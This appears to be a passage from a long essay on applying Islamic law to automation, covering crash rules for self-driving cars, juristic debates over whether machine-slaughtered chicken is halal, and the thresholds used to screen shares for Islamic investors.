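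Uncertainty is also a problem for the duty-based procedure, which removes every path that steers into someone who was safe. Suppose the swerve gave the person in the next lane a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, instead of 0.6. Read strictly, the procedure would still keep the car in its lane and sacrifice three people to avoid a risk that the person probably runs every time they cross a busy road. Jurists don't have to read al-Ghazali so strictly, because he was writing about throwing a man into the sea, where death was almost certain. But the programmer still has to choose a probability, somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 0.6, above which the car treats endangering a person as killing them, and the classical texts don't provide one.

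Goodall (2014) concluded in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that there is no obvious way to encode complex human morals effectively in software. The logic of the two procedures above takes only a few lines, but the numbers are the difficult part.

### Is staying in the lane also killing?

The case for staying relies on a distinction between killing and letting die. If the car swerves, it kills one person, and if it stays, it supposedly lets three people die. In the 1967 paper that introduced the trolley problem, the philosopher Philippa Foot similarly distinguished the duty not to harm people from the weaker duty to help them. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) retells her case with a man at a railway switch, but in Foot's version the tram driver must choose.

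A man at a switch can walk away, and the tram will kill five people without him, but the tram's driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Foot concluded that the driver faces two duties of the same kind, neither of which he can fully meet, and so should do the smaller harm. A self-driving car is much more like the driver, because it brought the danger onto the road and will itself kill the three if it stays in its lane.

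Al-Ghazali discussed a case that comes closer to this than the ship does. A man falls onto a child who is lying among other children. If he stays where he is, he will kill the child beneath him, and if he moves, he will kill another. Al-Ghazali offers three possible answers:

- The man should stay, because moving would be a new act, while keeping still requires no use of his power.
- He may choose, because there is no reason to prefer one child to another.
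- God has given no ruling for the case, so the man may do as he likes.

The first answer would keep the car in its lane, reasoning from the case of a man who has fallen and can keep still without effort. But a car at speed holds its lane only because its software adjusts the steering and brakes many times a second. The programmer also writes the crash rule at a desk, perhaps months before the crash, and typing "stay" is as much a new act in al-Ghazali's sense as typing "swerve". The distinction between killing and letting die is therefore much weaker for the programmer than for a person caught in an emergency, and this seems to be the best argument for the swerve.

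Al-Ghazali's case doesn't settle the question, because each choice in it kills one child, so he didn't have to say whether the man should move in order to kill fewer. A town could also have good reasons to want cars that stay in their lanes. People on a pavement can keep out of the way of a car that never leaves the road, but not of one that might swerve into them whenever that would kill fewer people.

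### The lesser of two harms

A legal maxim appears to settle the matter in favour of swerving. Irshaad Sedick, a South African scholar of Shafi'i law, cites it in *May One Commit Lesser Harm to Prevent Greater Harm?*, his reply to a question about the trolley problem. He uses the fourteenth-century jurist al-Zarkashi's version, which is that when harms conflict, people repel the greater by committing the lesser. Ibn Abd al-Salam reported a consensus on the principle.

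Sedick's example is mild. When a Bedouin began to urinate in the mosque, the Prophet told his companions not to stop him, because interrupting him would have caused a worse disturbance. Nobody died, and the only person who could have complained about the choice was the man who caused the problem. A consensus that people should tolerate a dirty floor to avoid a worse disturbance does not establish that killing someone is permissible.

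Sedick also cites two limits from Ibn Daqiq al-Id, a jurist who died in 1302. The maxim applies only when someone is certain that one of the two harms will occur, and it applies in principle, not as an absolute rule. The first limit raises the problem with sensors again, and the second leaves room for the Quranic ban on killing "except by right" (17:33). Sedick does not say whether the person in the question may divert the trolley. He asks for the greatest care in any decision that involves harm, which is sensible advice for a person but does not give a programmer a rule to encode.

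A companion maxim, which points the other way, is that people may not remove a harm by causing a similar one. In the standard example, a starving man may not take food from another starving man. Applied to the car, the maxim would forbid killing one pedestrian to save another, but it is less clear whether it would forbid killing one to save three. A jurist who counts lives could say that one death is a smaller harm than three, not a similar one, while a jurist who doesn't would say that each death is the same harm to the person who suffers it. The two readings of al-Ghazali and al-Shatibi differ on the same point, so the maxims don't resolve that disagreement.

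The maxim works well when one of the harms is only to property. Muslim jurists let a ship's master throw cargo overboard without the owners' consent when there was no time to ask, and most of them recommended starting with the heaviest goods within reach, whatever they were worth. The equivalent rule for a self-driving car is to hit a parked car rather than a pedestrian, however expensive the car is. Jurists on both sides could agree to that rule today and decide later who pays for the damage.

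### Does the passenger come first?

Carmakers have a commercial reason to put paying passengers first, but Islamic law gives passengers no such priority. Jurists agree that someone threatened with death may not kill an innocent person to escape, because his own life is worth no more than the other's. By the same reasoning, a car should not swerve into a pedestrian to save its passenger.

It is harder to say whether the car may sacrifice its passenger. Suppose the car is heading for a pedestrian, who has a 0.9 chance of dying, but can steer into a wall instead, with a 0.1 chance of killing its belted passenger. Under the welfare-based rule, the car steers into the wall. The duty-based procedure, as written above, rules that out because the passenger is safe unless the car turns, so the car hits the pedestrian. This result is odd because the rule is meant to stop people from saving themselves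 at the expense of others.

The procedure needs an amendment so that the people inside the car don't count as bystanders, because their journey created the danger. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government took a similar view, declaring that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. With the amendment, both rules would send the car into the wall. A jurist might hesitate if hitting the wall meant certain death, since the passenger's situation would then resemble that of the man on the ship. The passenger may also be a child, or someone who never agreed to the setting.

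### Choosing by lot

In the Quran, Jonah boards a loaded ship, draws lots with the other passengers, loses and ends up in the sea (37:139–142). The Urdu commentary *Tafsir Bayan ul Quran* explains that the ship was overloaded, and that when it began to sink, the people aboard drew lots to decide whom to throw off.

Some jurists took Jonah's case as a precedent. Later Maliki authors attribute to al-Lakhmi, an eleventh-century jurist from Kairouan, the view that passengers on a sinking ship may draw lots and throw out the loser. It remained a minority view even in his own school, and several Malikis objected that it broke the consensus against killing one person to save another. Ibn al-Arabi, a Maliki judge in Seville who died in 1148, called the idea unsound. He argued that Jonah's case applied only to a prophet and that throwing out a few men does not lighten a ship. He held that the passengers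 should throw out the cargo and then wait patiently for what God decrees.

One strong argument for a lottery is that everyone aboard gains from it. On a ship with 20 passengers, each will certainly die if nobody acts but has a 1 in 20 chance of dying if they draw lots, so all 20 could agree to it in advance. The lottery also partly answers al-Ghazali's objection, because nobody picks the victim.

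In the crash with three people in one lane and one in the next, the lottery loses this advantage, because the single pedestrian is safe unless the car turns. A programmer would also have to choose among several lotteries, which lead to different results:

| Lottery | Chance that the car swerves | Risk to each of the three | Risk to the one | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.65 |
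| One ticket for each person | 3/4 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 1.125 |
| Equal risk for everyone | 3/5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

In the second lottery, each of the four people holds a ticket, and the car spares the winner's lane. In the third, the programmer sets the chance of swerving, *p*, so that both risks match: 0.6 × *p* = 0.9 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.6. Each version is fair in some sense, but kills more people on average than always swerving. A lottery makes more sense when there is one pedestrian on each side and the risks are equal, the kind of tie that al-Shatibi doubted would ever occur. Jurists have long accepted drawing lots between people with equal claims, but for matters such as dividing property, and al-Ghazali would still object to drawing them over a life.

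### Are such crashes too rare to matter?

Many engineers consider the discussion a distraction. *According to Whose Morals?* lists their objections that real emergencies offer more than two options, that nobody can calculate in advance who will be hurt, and that true dilemmas are extremely rare in modern automated systems, whose developers concentrate on avoiding collisions. The paper still defends the thought experiment as a way to make moral beliefs explicit, and points out that mathematics and physics use extreme examples too.

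Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, argued in a 2014 paper on crashes that automated cars will almost certainly crash sometimes, even when every sensor and algorithm works perfectly. Goodall added that a car can predict several ways of crashing and choose among them, unlike a train, which can't steer, or an aircraft, for which every collision is a catastrophe. But in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), Goodall warned that the trolley problem could marginalise the field if the public came to see it as the only ethical question about these cars, and proposed risk management as an alternative.

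*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) argues that an automated car must continuously decide how to allocate risk, as it does whenever it chooses how closely to follow the vehicle ahead. Each of these choices carries a tiny risk, but a fleet makes so many that together they may cause more deaths than all the dilemmas it faces.

Here is an invented example. A car is passing between a cyclist and a lorry, and it can keep to the middle or move 30 centimetres towards the lorry. In the middle, each pass carries a 3 in 10 million chance of killing the cyclist and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing the passenger. Nearer the lorry, the chances are 1 and 2 in 10 million. A fleet that makes 100 million such passes a year would produce these results:

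| Position | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Nearer the lorry | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Across 100 million passes, moving over saves 20 cyclists and kills ten more passengers. The uncertainty about any single crash almost disappears at that scale, so the company that sets the position for the whole fleet knows with near-certainty that more of its passengers will die. The company's choice therefore resembles the case of al-Ghazali's ship, though nobody would see this by watching one car.

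A duty-based jurist can probably still accept the move. Nobody is steering at a particular person, and each passenger bears about as much risk as people accept whenever they travel. Many passengers also cycle. For someone who makes as many of these passes on a bicycle as in a car, the combined risk of one pass by each would fall from 4 to 3 in 10 million, so people could agree to this setting in advance, as they could to the lottery on the ship. People who only ride in cars would face more risk, and a jurist would have to explain why they should.

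Classical law offers more guidance here than for the dramatic cases. Hanafi jurists held that everyone may use the public road provided they avoid the harms they can. A jurist and an engineer could use that rule to set a speed limit near schools or a minimum distance from cyclists, without first deciding whether al-Ghazali or al-Shatibi was right. The objection that dilemmas are rare is therefore sound advice about where to focus effort. A crash rule is still needed, because even a car that meets a dilemma once in a billion kilometres will respond to it in some way.

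### What cars on the road do

No car in service, including the robotaxis that the Chinese company WeRide operates in Abu Dhabi, is known to follow a crash rule taken from Islamic law or any other religion. The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that no such rule is in use, because companies publish little about how their software behaves in the last second before a collision. But it would be unusual for a company to install a religious rule in a Muslim country and not announce it.

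Automatic emergency systems usually brake in the lane, sometimes with a limited swerve if there is clear space beside the car. Engineers favour this because tyres have limited grip, and any grip used for turning can't be used for braking. A car that stays in its lane is also easier for other road users to predict. In the crash with three people ahead and one to the side, such a system would do what al-Ghazali's ruling on the ship requires, although its designers did not have that ruling in mind.

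Germany has come closest to writing a crash rule into law. Its 2021 act on autonomous driving requires self-driving cars to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If people will be in danger whichever way the car goes, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The act does not specify whether saving three people takes priority over saving one.

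## Is meat halal if a machine makes the cut?

Whether machine-cut meat is halal (lawful to eat) depends on which jurist the buyer follows. Many jurists accept chicken from an automatic blade if a qualified person starts the blade and says the name of God. Others reject it, either because nobody has said God's name over each bird or because they regard the machine as the slaughterer. Crash rules for cars are still mostly hypothetical, but factories have killed chickens by machine for decades, so jurists have ruled on equipment they could visit, and certifiers have tried to enforce the rulings.

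### The conditions of a valid slaughter

Ul Haq (2012), in *The Fiqh of mechanical slaughter*, a paper for the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America, sets out the conditions that Sunni jurists apply to an animal under human control:

- The slaughterer is a sane Muslim, Jew or Christian who is old enough to understand the act.
- The slaughterer says the name of God (tasmiya), usually in the words "Bismillah, Allahu akbar" ("In the name of God, God is greatest").
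- The tool is sharp, and is not a tooth or a nail.
- The cut severs enough of the four vessels in the throat, which are the windpipe, the gullet and two large blood vessels.
- The animal is alive at the cut and dies from it.

The schools differ on what the cut must sever. Abu Hanifa required any three of the windpipe, the gullet and the two blood vessels. Malik required the windpipe and both blood vessels. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools require only the windpipe and gullet.

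Jurists also differ on whether the slaughterer must say God's name. The Quran (6:121) tells believers not to eat meat over which God's name has not been mentioned. Hanafi, Maliki and Hanbali jurists treat saying the name as a condition of valid slaughter, but excuse a slaughterer who forgets. Shafi'i jurists only recommend saying it.

Most Twelver Shia jurists also say that the blade must be iron and that the animal must face Mecca, according to *Industrial slaughter*, in the Encyclopedia of Contemporary Jurisprudence. Some of them take "iron" to mean any sharp blade, and some require only that the front of the neck face Mecca. A factory could arrange this by choosing the direction in which the birds pass the blade.

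An animal is unlawful to eat by default, until its killing meets the conditions of Islamic law. Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani jurist of the Hanafi school, bases this rule in *The Islamic Laws of Animal Slaughter* on a hadith about a hunter who found a dead animal with his own dog and a strange dog beside it. The Prophet told him not to eat it, because he had said God's name only over his own dog and could not tell which dog had made the kill.

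### One bird under two schools

Suppose a Muslim butcher cuts a live chicken's throat with a sharp knife, severs all four vessels and deliberately says nothing.

| Condition | This bird | Hanafi | Shafi'i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified slaughterer | Sane adult Muslim | Pass | Pass |
| Sharp tool | Steel knife | Pass | Pass |
| Alive at the cut | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Vessels | All four | Pass (needs any three) | Pass (needs windpipe and gullet) |
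| Name of God | Deliberately left out | Fail | Pass (recommended only) |
| **Verdict** | | **Unlawful** | **Lawful, but disliked** |

If the butcher had forgotten to say God's name, the bird would be halal under both schools. The row for the name therefore needs three values (said, forgotten or deliberately omitted), and a microphone could detect that the name wasn't said but not why.

The Shafi'i school is sometimes the stricter one. If the butcher says God's name and cuts the windpipe and both blood vessels but misses the gullet, the chicken is lawful under Abu Hanifa's rule and unlawful under the Shafi'i rule. A slaughterhouse that sells to followers of both schools has to say God's name and cut the windpipe, the gullet and at least one blood vessel.

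The Shafi'i position on saying God's name seems to remove the main obstacle to machine slaughter, and at least one certifier has relied on it. But Ul Haq notes that the omission must not come from disrespect for religion. Some jurists also withdraw the permission from a slaughterer who habitually omits the name because he thinks it unimportant. That might apply to a factory where nobody says it. Usmani points out that al-Ghazali, though a Shafi'i, sided with the majority on this question.

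### A poultry line, step by step

1. Workers hang live chickens by the legs from hooks on a moving chain.
2. The chain draws their heads through electrified water, which stuns them so that they hang still.
3. It carries their necks past a circular blade spinning at high speed.
4. One or two people stand behind the blade and cut by hand any bird it has missed.
5. The birds bleed, and hot water then loosens their feathers for plucking.

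Some plants leave out the electric current. In *Mechanical Animal Slaughter* (2017), the British certifier HMC (the Halal Monitoring Committee) describes lines that kill up to 140 chickens a minute, or 8,400 an hour. A line that kills 10,000 an hour kills about 2.8 birds a second.

Plants differ more in whether and how they invoke the name of God. IslamQA's *A Research on Mechanical Slaughter*, a detailed Hanafi answer by Faraz ibn Adam in Leicester, begins with a questioner's list of the methods in use. Some plants leave the name out, and others play a recording, engrave the words on the blade or write them on a nearby wall. In others, a worker recites near the blade, or the operator says the name once when switching on the machine in the morning.

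### Is the bird alive when it reaches the blade?

A bird that dies in the electrified stunning bath is carrion, and no later cut can make it lawful. Usmani cites a hadith that forbids eating game found drowned, because the hunter cannot know whether the water or the arrow killed it. A chicken that comes out of the bath without moving raises the same doubt.

Jurists have conflicting information about how often electrical stunning kills chickens. Ul Haq writes that chickens survive 70 or 80 volts but die at once above 100. Usmani says the current usually doesn't kill, yet in his conclusions he cites experts who estimated that it stops the heart in 90% of chickens. Both could be right about different plants, because the current through each bird depends on the equipment's settings, the bird's size and how many birds share the bath. A limit on voltage alone is therefore a poor rule for a standard.

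The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists based in Jeddah, ruled on stunning in *Animal Slaughters* (1997). According to ul Haq, it forbade electric shocks for chickens because too many died before the cut. It returned to stunning in *Resolution No. 263 (8/26) Stunning Birds and Animals Before Slaughter* (2025), so the 1997 ruling may no longer be its current position.

Abdullah, Borilova and Steinhauserova (2019), in *Halal Criteria Versus Conventional Slaughter Technology*, give a more practical criterion, that stunning must be reversible. A plant can test this by taking some birds off the chain after the bath and seeing whether they wake. The sample has to be large, because even if the bath were killing 5% of birds, or 500 an hour on this line, all the birds in a sample of 60 would still wake about one time in 22.

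The traditional signs of life are little help after stunning, which is meant to stop the bird from moving. Some Twelver jurists, for example, look for a blink or a movement of the leg or tail. Jurists also disagree about how much life must remain. Abu Hanifa accepted any remaining life, while his students Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani required a more stable condition.

Leaving out the stunning current would remove the doubt, but it would make the blade less accurate, because a struggling bird may be cut in the wrong place. The questioner on IslamQA is surprised that some muftis permit machine slaughter while opposing all stunning, and suspects they do not know how closely the two are connected.

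### Who is the slaughterer?

The person who says God's name must be the one who slaughters the animal, so jurists must first decide who counts as the slaughterer when a machine makes the cut. IslamQA sets out three answers from Hanafi scholars.

Mufti Mahmood of Pakistan held that electricity does the killing and that the operator only removes a barrier to it. He and others who share this view compare the operator to a Muslim who says God's name and then cuts a rope holding a knife above an animal. The knife's weight kills the animal, so they consider the meat unlawful.

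Rasheed Ahmed replied that the two cases differ. The knife's weight is there before anyone cuts the rope, but no current flows until the operator presses the button and joins two pieces of metal. He compared cutting the rope to removing a metal plate that blocks a fire, which only takes away a barrier, and pressing the button to laying fuel in front of the fire, which directly causes it to spread. On this view, the operator is the slaughterer.

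The physics supports Mahmood's position. An open switch already has voltage across it, just as a hanging knife already has weight, and in both cases a person removes what was stopping the current or the knife.

The Indian jurist Khalid Saifullah Rahmani makes an argument that does not depend on how a switch works. A legal maxim assigns an act to its direct agent rather than to someone who caused it indirectly. But here the direct agent is an electric current, which is lifeless and cannot be the subject of a ruling, so responsibility for the cut falls on the person who caused it indirectly. This seems the best of the three arguments. It also explains why the answer would change if the operator had instead released the hand of an unqualified man holding a knife, since that man could himself be the slaughterer.

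The late Iranian jurist Mahmoud Hashemi Shahroudi reached a similar conclusion for Twelver Shia law. According to the Encyclopedia of Contemporary Jurisprudence, he held that an act belongs to a person as long as nobody else's will intervenes between the decision and the result, however complex the tool or long the delay.

He also dealt with a machine that is already running when the birds arrive. In that case, the slaughterer is the worker who finishes attaching each bird and says God's name while doing so. On a line of 10,000 birds an hour, ten workers would each hang one bird every 3.6 seconds, which leaves time for a short invocation.

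Having the workers who hang the birds say God's name may be the most practical solution for a continuous line, though not every Hanafi would accept it. Usmani rejects an invocation by someone who merely stands beside the blade, because that person did not start the machine, turn the knife or bring the chickens to it. The workers who hang the birds do bring them to the knife, but they would still have to satisfy the Hanafi rule against a long pause between the invocation and the cut.

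### One invocation for 10,000 birds

Classical jurists considered how many animals one invocation can cover. If a man lays one sheep on top of another and cuts both throats with a single stroke, Hanafi jurists accept one invocation for both. If he cuts them one after the other, he has to say God's name twice. If he says it while looking at his flock, then picks out a sheep and slaughters it without repeating it, the sheep is unlawful.

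A rotating blade cuts birds one after the other, so under these rules each bird needs its own invocation. At 2.8 birds a second, the speaker has 0.36 seconds for each. The shortest invocation the Hanafi school accepts is a single word, "Allah", as Tuan Sidek and Ahmad (2018) note in *Penggunaan Pisau Mekanikal dalam Industri Sembelihan Ayam Halal*, a Malaysian study of mechanical blades. A fast speaker might keep this up for a minute or two, but not for a whole shift, and would also have to intend each word for a particular bird.

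Suppose instead that the operator says "Bismillah" once a second, each time for one bird. That covers 3,600 of the 10,000 birds slaughtered in an hour. The plant then mixes the carcasses, and IslamQA applies a rule that if at least half of a batch is unlawful and nobody can tell which part, all of it is unlawful. Because the other 6,400 birds are unlawful, the 3,600 would be too.

The time limit between saying God's name and making the cut is another obstacle. Hanafi jurists allow a slaughterer to take a sip of water in between, but not to hold a conversation. According to IslamQA, contemporary jurists limit the gap to between half a minute and a minute. Even if one invocation could cover a series of birds, it would cover only about 167.

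Jurists who accept a single invocation treat the whole run of the machine as one act. Ul Haq reports how the scholars at two seminars of the Islamic Fiqh Academy of India divided on the question. If a Muslim operator says the name once at the start of the hour, and every bird is alive and properly cut, their positions and those of two other bodies lead to these results:

| Position | Held by | Lawful birds out of 10,000 |
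|---|---|---|
| The machine is the slaughterer | A few scholars at the Indian seminars | 0 |
| The name covers only the first bird | The majority there | 1 |
| The name covers every bird until the machine stops | Rahmani and others there | 10,000 |
| The name covers one group of birds | The Jeddah academy | 10,000, if they count as one group |
| One invocation by the operator is enough | Egypt's Dar al-Ifta | 10,000 |

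No measurement of the line could settle this, because the disagreement is over what counts as one act.

In 2003, a slaughterhouse owner asked Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, about a machine that killed chickens without human intervention and an operator who said "Bismillah, Allahu akbar" once. Its answer, *Mechanical slaughtering*, permitted this method. Nearly all of the reasoning is about the blade, which qualifies because it cuts the vessels and makes the blood flow. The answer does not explain why one invocation is enough, which is the point on which other jurists disagree.

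Ul Haq tries to define the group that an invocation covers. He says the operator should include all the birds for a set period, such as two hours, in the intention and gather them in one place before starting. On this line, that would mean having 20,000 chickens on site. If the machine stops, the operator has to begin again. These conditions are inconsistent with his requirement elsewhere in the paper that the machine cut all the birds at the same time, which he concedes no existing machine does.

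He does suggest a machine that would satisfy the stricter set, a large wheel with a sharp edge that kills hundreds of birds in one movement. If it killed 100 at a time, it would need to operate only once every 36 seconds to match the line's speed, leaving plenty of time for an invocation. The majority at the Indian seminars would have accepted such a machine.

Other jurists adjust the number of invocations to the speed of the line. In *Halal food Guide 3/11*, a speaker attributes to Ayatollah Sistani, a senior Twelver jurist in Iraq, the view that the person who starts the machine should stay there and keep saying "Bismillah", without matching each word to a bird. In *Different Questions About Shari’ah Compliant Slaughtering*, Al-Mawrid, an institute founded by the Pakistani scholar Javed Ahmad Ghamidi, accepts one invocation when the gap between birds is too short for separate ones. But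 the plant's owner chooses the gap, so a butcher could escape the duty to repeat the name by working faster.

### Can a recording say the name?

Most of the jurists who discuss recordings reject them. Ul Haq and IslamQA both require the slaughterer to speak, and the Hanafi scholar Faraz Rabbani requires a living human being in *Could Machine Slaughter Meat Be Regarded the Same as Hand Slaughter?*. Ayatollahs Khamenei and Sistani do not accept a recording either, and the Encyclopedia of Contemporary Jurisprudence gives two reasons: the slaughterer and the speaker must be the same person, and the speaker must intend the slaughter.

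The Lebanese Twelver jurist Muhammad Hussein Fadlallah disagreed, because he found nothing in the texts that requires the slaughterer to say God's name personally. He reasoned that people blame whoever plays a recorded slander, so a slaughterer who switches on a recording in order to invoke God's name should get credit for the invocation. He still advised caution. His argument depends on the slaughterer's intention, so it would not cover a recording that somebody else left playing all day.

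In another fatwa, *Mechanical Slaughtering*, Egypt's Dar al-Ifta responded to a questioner who described shackled chickens, an electrified bath, an automatic blade and a cassette recorder above the machine that played the invocation several times. Dar al-Ifta permitted the method provided that the bath certainly does not kill the birds and the blade does. Its answer doesn't mention the cassette, but this omission is weak evidence for or against accepting a recorded invocation. It could be read as approval, though the answer also quotes a hadith in which mentioning God's name is one of the requirements.

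### What certifiers ask for

Malaysia's national fatwa committee permitted machine slaughter in April 2000. It required a Muslim operator to say God's name before pressing the switch, watch the birds, stay at the blade and do no other work. The national halal standard, MS 1500, included guidelines for machine slaughter in its 2004 edition, but the 2009 edition dropped them. Tuan Sidek and Ahmad weigh the benefits and harms of mechanical blades by the purposes of Islamic law. They conclude that the blades are permissible in principle, but that using them in practice requires very strict guidelines and continuous monitoring.

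In 2013, scholars at the Halal Food Authority, another British certifier, accepted machine slaughter based on the Shafi'i position on saying God's name. But the certifier found the monitoring too difficult, and in March 2014 it stopped certifying plants that used the method. The Islamic Coordinating Council of Victoria, in Australia, has a rule that is easier to check. An operator who leaves the machine must stop the blade, and the replacement must restart it and say the name.

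Some requirements for machine slaughter cannot be met at full line speed. The conditions in Mathabah's *Machine Slaughtered Chicken* include an invocation when the operator presses the button and another by the same operator "on each and every chicken". The 2023 rules of the Canadian certifier CHFCA, as quoted in Fatwa.ca's *CHFCA Halal Certification & Machine Slaughter*, also called for a Muslim to recite over the chickens as the blade cut them. A plant that took Mathabah's per-chicken invocation literally would have to slow its line to the speed of human speech, and would then have little reason to use a machine.

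### The trained hunting dog

Islamic law has long accepted one case in which a single invocation covers several deaths at a distance. A hunter says the name of God when releasing a trained dog and does not have to repeat it at the kill. Whatever the dog kills on that outing is lawful, even if it is not the animal the hunter had in mind.

The operator of a slaughter machine starts the blade much as a hunter releases a dog, and the birds die later, one after another. Usmani takes this comparison seriously, but says the main difficulty is that the hunting rule belongs to "forced" slaughter. That category applies to animals people cannot control, and a chicken on a hook is entirely under control.

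He considers extending the rule anyway, because demand for meat is high, slaughterers seem to be scarce and Islamic law relieves hardship. But he is not convinced. He offers the idea to other scholars and declines to issue a fatwa based on it, mainly because workers can cut by hand.

This is the right reason to hesitate. The law relaxed the requirement because a hunter cannot get close enough to a running gazelle to say God's name over it. In a factory, the difficulty comes from the speed of the chain, which the manager can reduce.

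The hunting rules would also impose conditions that fit a factory poorly. In hunting, God's name is said over the tool, so a hunter who says it over one arrow and then shoots another has to say it again. Likewise, a plant that replaced its blade at midday would need a new invocation. A strange dog that joins the hunt also makes the catch doubtful, and a bath that might have killed the bird raises the same doubt.

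### What changes when software starts the blade?

The questioner in IslamQA asks what would happen if someone started the machine by clicking a computer button in an office, but the answer doesn't address that case. The hunting rules are more useful here, because jurists had to decide whose act it was when a dog did the killing. If the dog sets off by itself, its catch is not lawful unless the hunter reaches the animal alive and slaughters it. Four ways of using software correspond roughly to hunting cases:

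| What the software does | Closest hunting case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the blade when an operator clicks | The hunter releases the dog | The operator may not see the birds |
| Starts it at a time set the evening before | The hunter sets a trap | The name comes hours before the cut |
| Restarts it after a jam | The dog sets off by itself | Nobody releases it or says the name |
| Steers a blade that a person has started | The dog chooses its prey | The birds are under control |

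Malaysia's 2000 fatwa requires the operator to watch the birds, and IslamQA.info's *How is “Bismillah” to be said when slaughtering chickens* includes the opinion of the Saudi jurist Ibn Uthaymin that the birds should be in front of the operator. An operator in another building would meet neither condition, although starting the machine with a click in an office is no different from pressing a button on it if the only question is who caused the cut.

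A timer, unlike a button, separates the question of whose act the cut is from the question of whether God's name was said at the right time. Under Hashemi Shahroudi's test, the cut at five in the morning still belongs to the supervisor who set the timer the evening before, because no other will has intervened. But God's name should be said at the start of the slaughter, when the supervisor was probably asleep. Hanafi jurists who allow a minute between the name and the cut would not allow eleven hours.

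Classical jurists disagreed about a similar device, sickles set as a trap for game. Ibn Qudama, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1223, held that the game they kill is lawful if the hunter says God's name while setting them. He attributes the opposite view to al-Shafi'i, on the grounds that the sickles did the killing and nobody performed a slaughter, as if someone had set up a knife and it had cut a sheep's throat. So a plant that relies on the Shafi'i school to avoid the requirement to say God's name might find that the same school objects to a blade that starts when nobody is there.

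Automation breaks the rules most clearly when the machine restarts itself after a jam. The Jeddah academy and ul Haq both require a new invocation after an interruption, even when a person is in charge. If software clears the jam and restarts the blade by itself, nobody says God's name, and no bird killed after that is halal under their rules. An engineer could prevent this by programming the machine to stay off until a qualified operator says the name and presses a button.

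Hanafi law may also allow a partial remedy. According to the *Hidaya*, when a hunting dog sets off by itself, its catch is acceptable if a Muslim then urges it on and it responds. An operator who confirmed an automatic start before the first bird arrived would be in a similar position, but only if the blade could not continue without that confirmation. Merely acknowledging a message on a screen would not be enough.

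Letting software steer the blade makes the least difference to who counts as the slaughterer. Software that raises or lowers the blade to suit each bird has less independence than a hunting dog, which chooses what to chase, and Islamic law still credits the dog's catch to the hunter. It would be strange to deny that a person is the slaughterer just because software adjusts the blade's height. The dog does have to be trained, and the equivalent for software would be tests showing that it starts and stops only on command.

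A questioner in another IslamQA exchange describes a machine whose blade turns only while a Muslim holds down a button and repeats "Bismillah". The plant uses it only for the one or two birds in a hundred that its human slaughterers miss, so they come through one at a time. Each cut therefore has its own operator, intention and invocation. This design would also work with software that aims the blade, provided that releasing the button always stops the blade.

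### Cutting by hand

Every automatic line depends on some hand slaughter. Ul Haq estimates that the blade misses or wrongly cuts 5% to 10% of birds, which is 500 to 1,000 an hour on this line. The person stationed after the blade has between 3.6 and 7.2 seconds for each of these birds, enough time to say God's name and make a cut. That person must also be a qualified slaughterer, and an invocation made when the machine started does not cover these birds.

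If the blade severs too few of a bird's vessels, the bird needs another cut while it is still alive. Workers must remove any bird that has died from a cut to the stomach, because it is unlawful. If they overlook a live bird, it may die in the hot water, which also makes it unlawful. Only the birds on the line that the blade misses completely, and that someone then cuts by hand while saying the name of God, satisfy nearly every jurist in the dispute.

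Usmani recommends replacing the mechanical blade with about four Muslims who take turns cutting the birds by hand, and leaving the chain, the plucking and the packing to machines. A large slaughterhouse on the island of Réunion tried this at his suggestion, and he reports that output did not fall. He saw the same arrangement near Durban, in a plant that produced thousands of chickens a day. A Canadian plant was also willing, but the Muslim organisation that certified its meat rejected the proposal.

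Ul Haq's examples do not show that four people could handle 10,000 birds an hour. Each person would have to say God's name, find the throat and cut it in 1.44 seconds, 2,500 times an hour. With eight people, each would have 2.9 seconds per bird, which is more realistic, although they would need breaks. Ul Haq expects hand slaughter to cost slightly more and thinks Muslim customers would pay the difference.

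## Which other halal checks can software make?

Software already screens shares for Islamic investors and calculates prayer times, and researchers have tested it on slaughter lines and ingredient labels. Generally, a religious body sets a limit, the software compares a measurement with it, and a person handles the cases that don't fit. The software establishes facts but doesn't make the religious ruling. The facts are fairly easy to obtain for shares and prayer times, but the authorities disagree about the limits. On a slaughter line, the measurement is difficult, and most of the evidence comes from small trials.

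### Screening shares

Islamic law forbids interest (riba), yet nearly every listed company borrows at interest or earns it on deposits. *Shari'ah Screening in the Islamic Capital Markets*, by Merah, describes the compromise adopted by AAOIFI, the Islamic finance standards body where he is secretary general. Interest is never allowed, "not even 1%", but because shareholders do not control a company's decisions, they may hold its shares if the company stays within certain limits and they give the impermissible part of their income to charity. They also have a moral duty to object at the company's general meeting.

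The software first excludes companies by line of business. MSCI (2025), which compiles lists of shares for investment funds to follow, leaves out of its Islamic indices companies in businesses such as alcohol, tobacco, pork, conventional banking, weapons, gambling, music, cinema and hotels. It also excludes any company that earns more than 5% of its income from such activities and interest combined. People had to make some fine distinctions before any program could apply MSCI's list, such as counting online dating as adult entertainment but exempting matrimonial services.

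The second stage limits debt and interest-bearing assets. The Fiqh Council of North America's *Halal Stock Investing* gives AAOIFI's current limits, and IFN Investor's *Islamic asset management* adds that AAOIFI measures debt against a company's average market value over 12 months. The source for the other index provider in this table, FTSE Russell, is its *IdealRatings Islamic Indices* (2024).

| | AAOIFI | FTSE Russell | MSCI main series | MSCI M-Series |
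|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30% | 30% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| Cash and interest-bearing assets | 30% (deposits only) | 30% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| Divided by | Market value (12-month average for debt) | 12-month average market value | Total assets | 36-month average market value |

AAOIFI also caps impermissible income at 5%. Both index providers also limit cash plus money owed by customers. FTSE Russell's limit is 67% of total assets, and MSCI's is 70% of total assets or 49% of market value.

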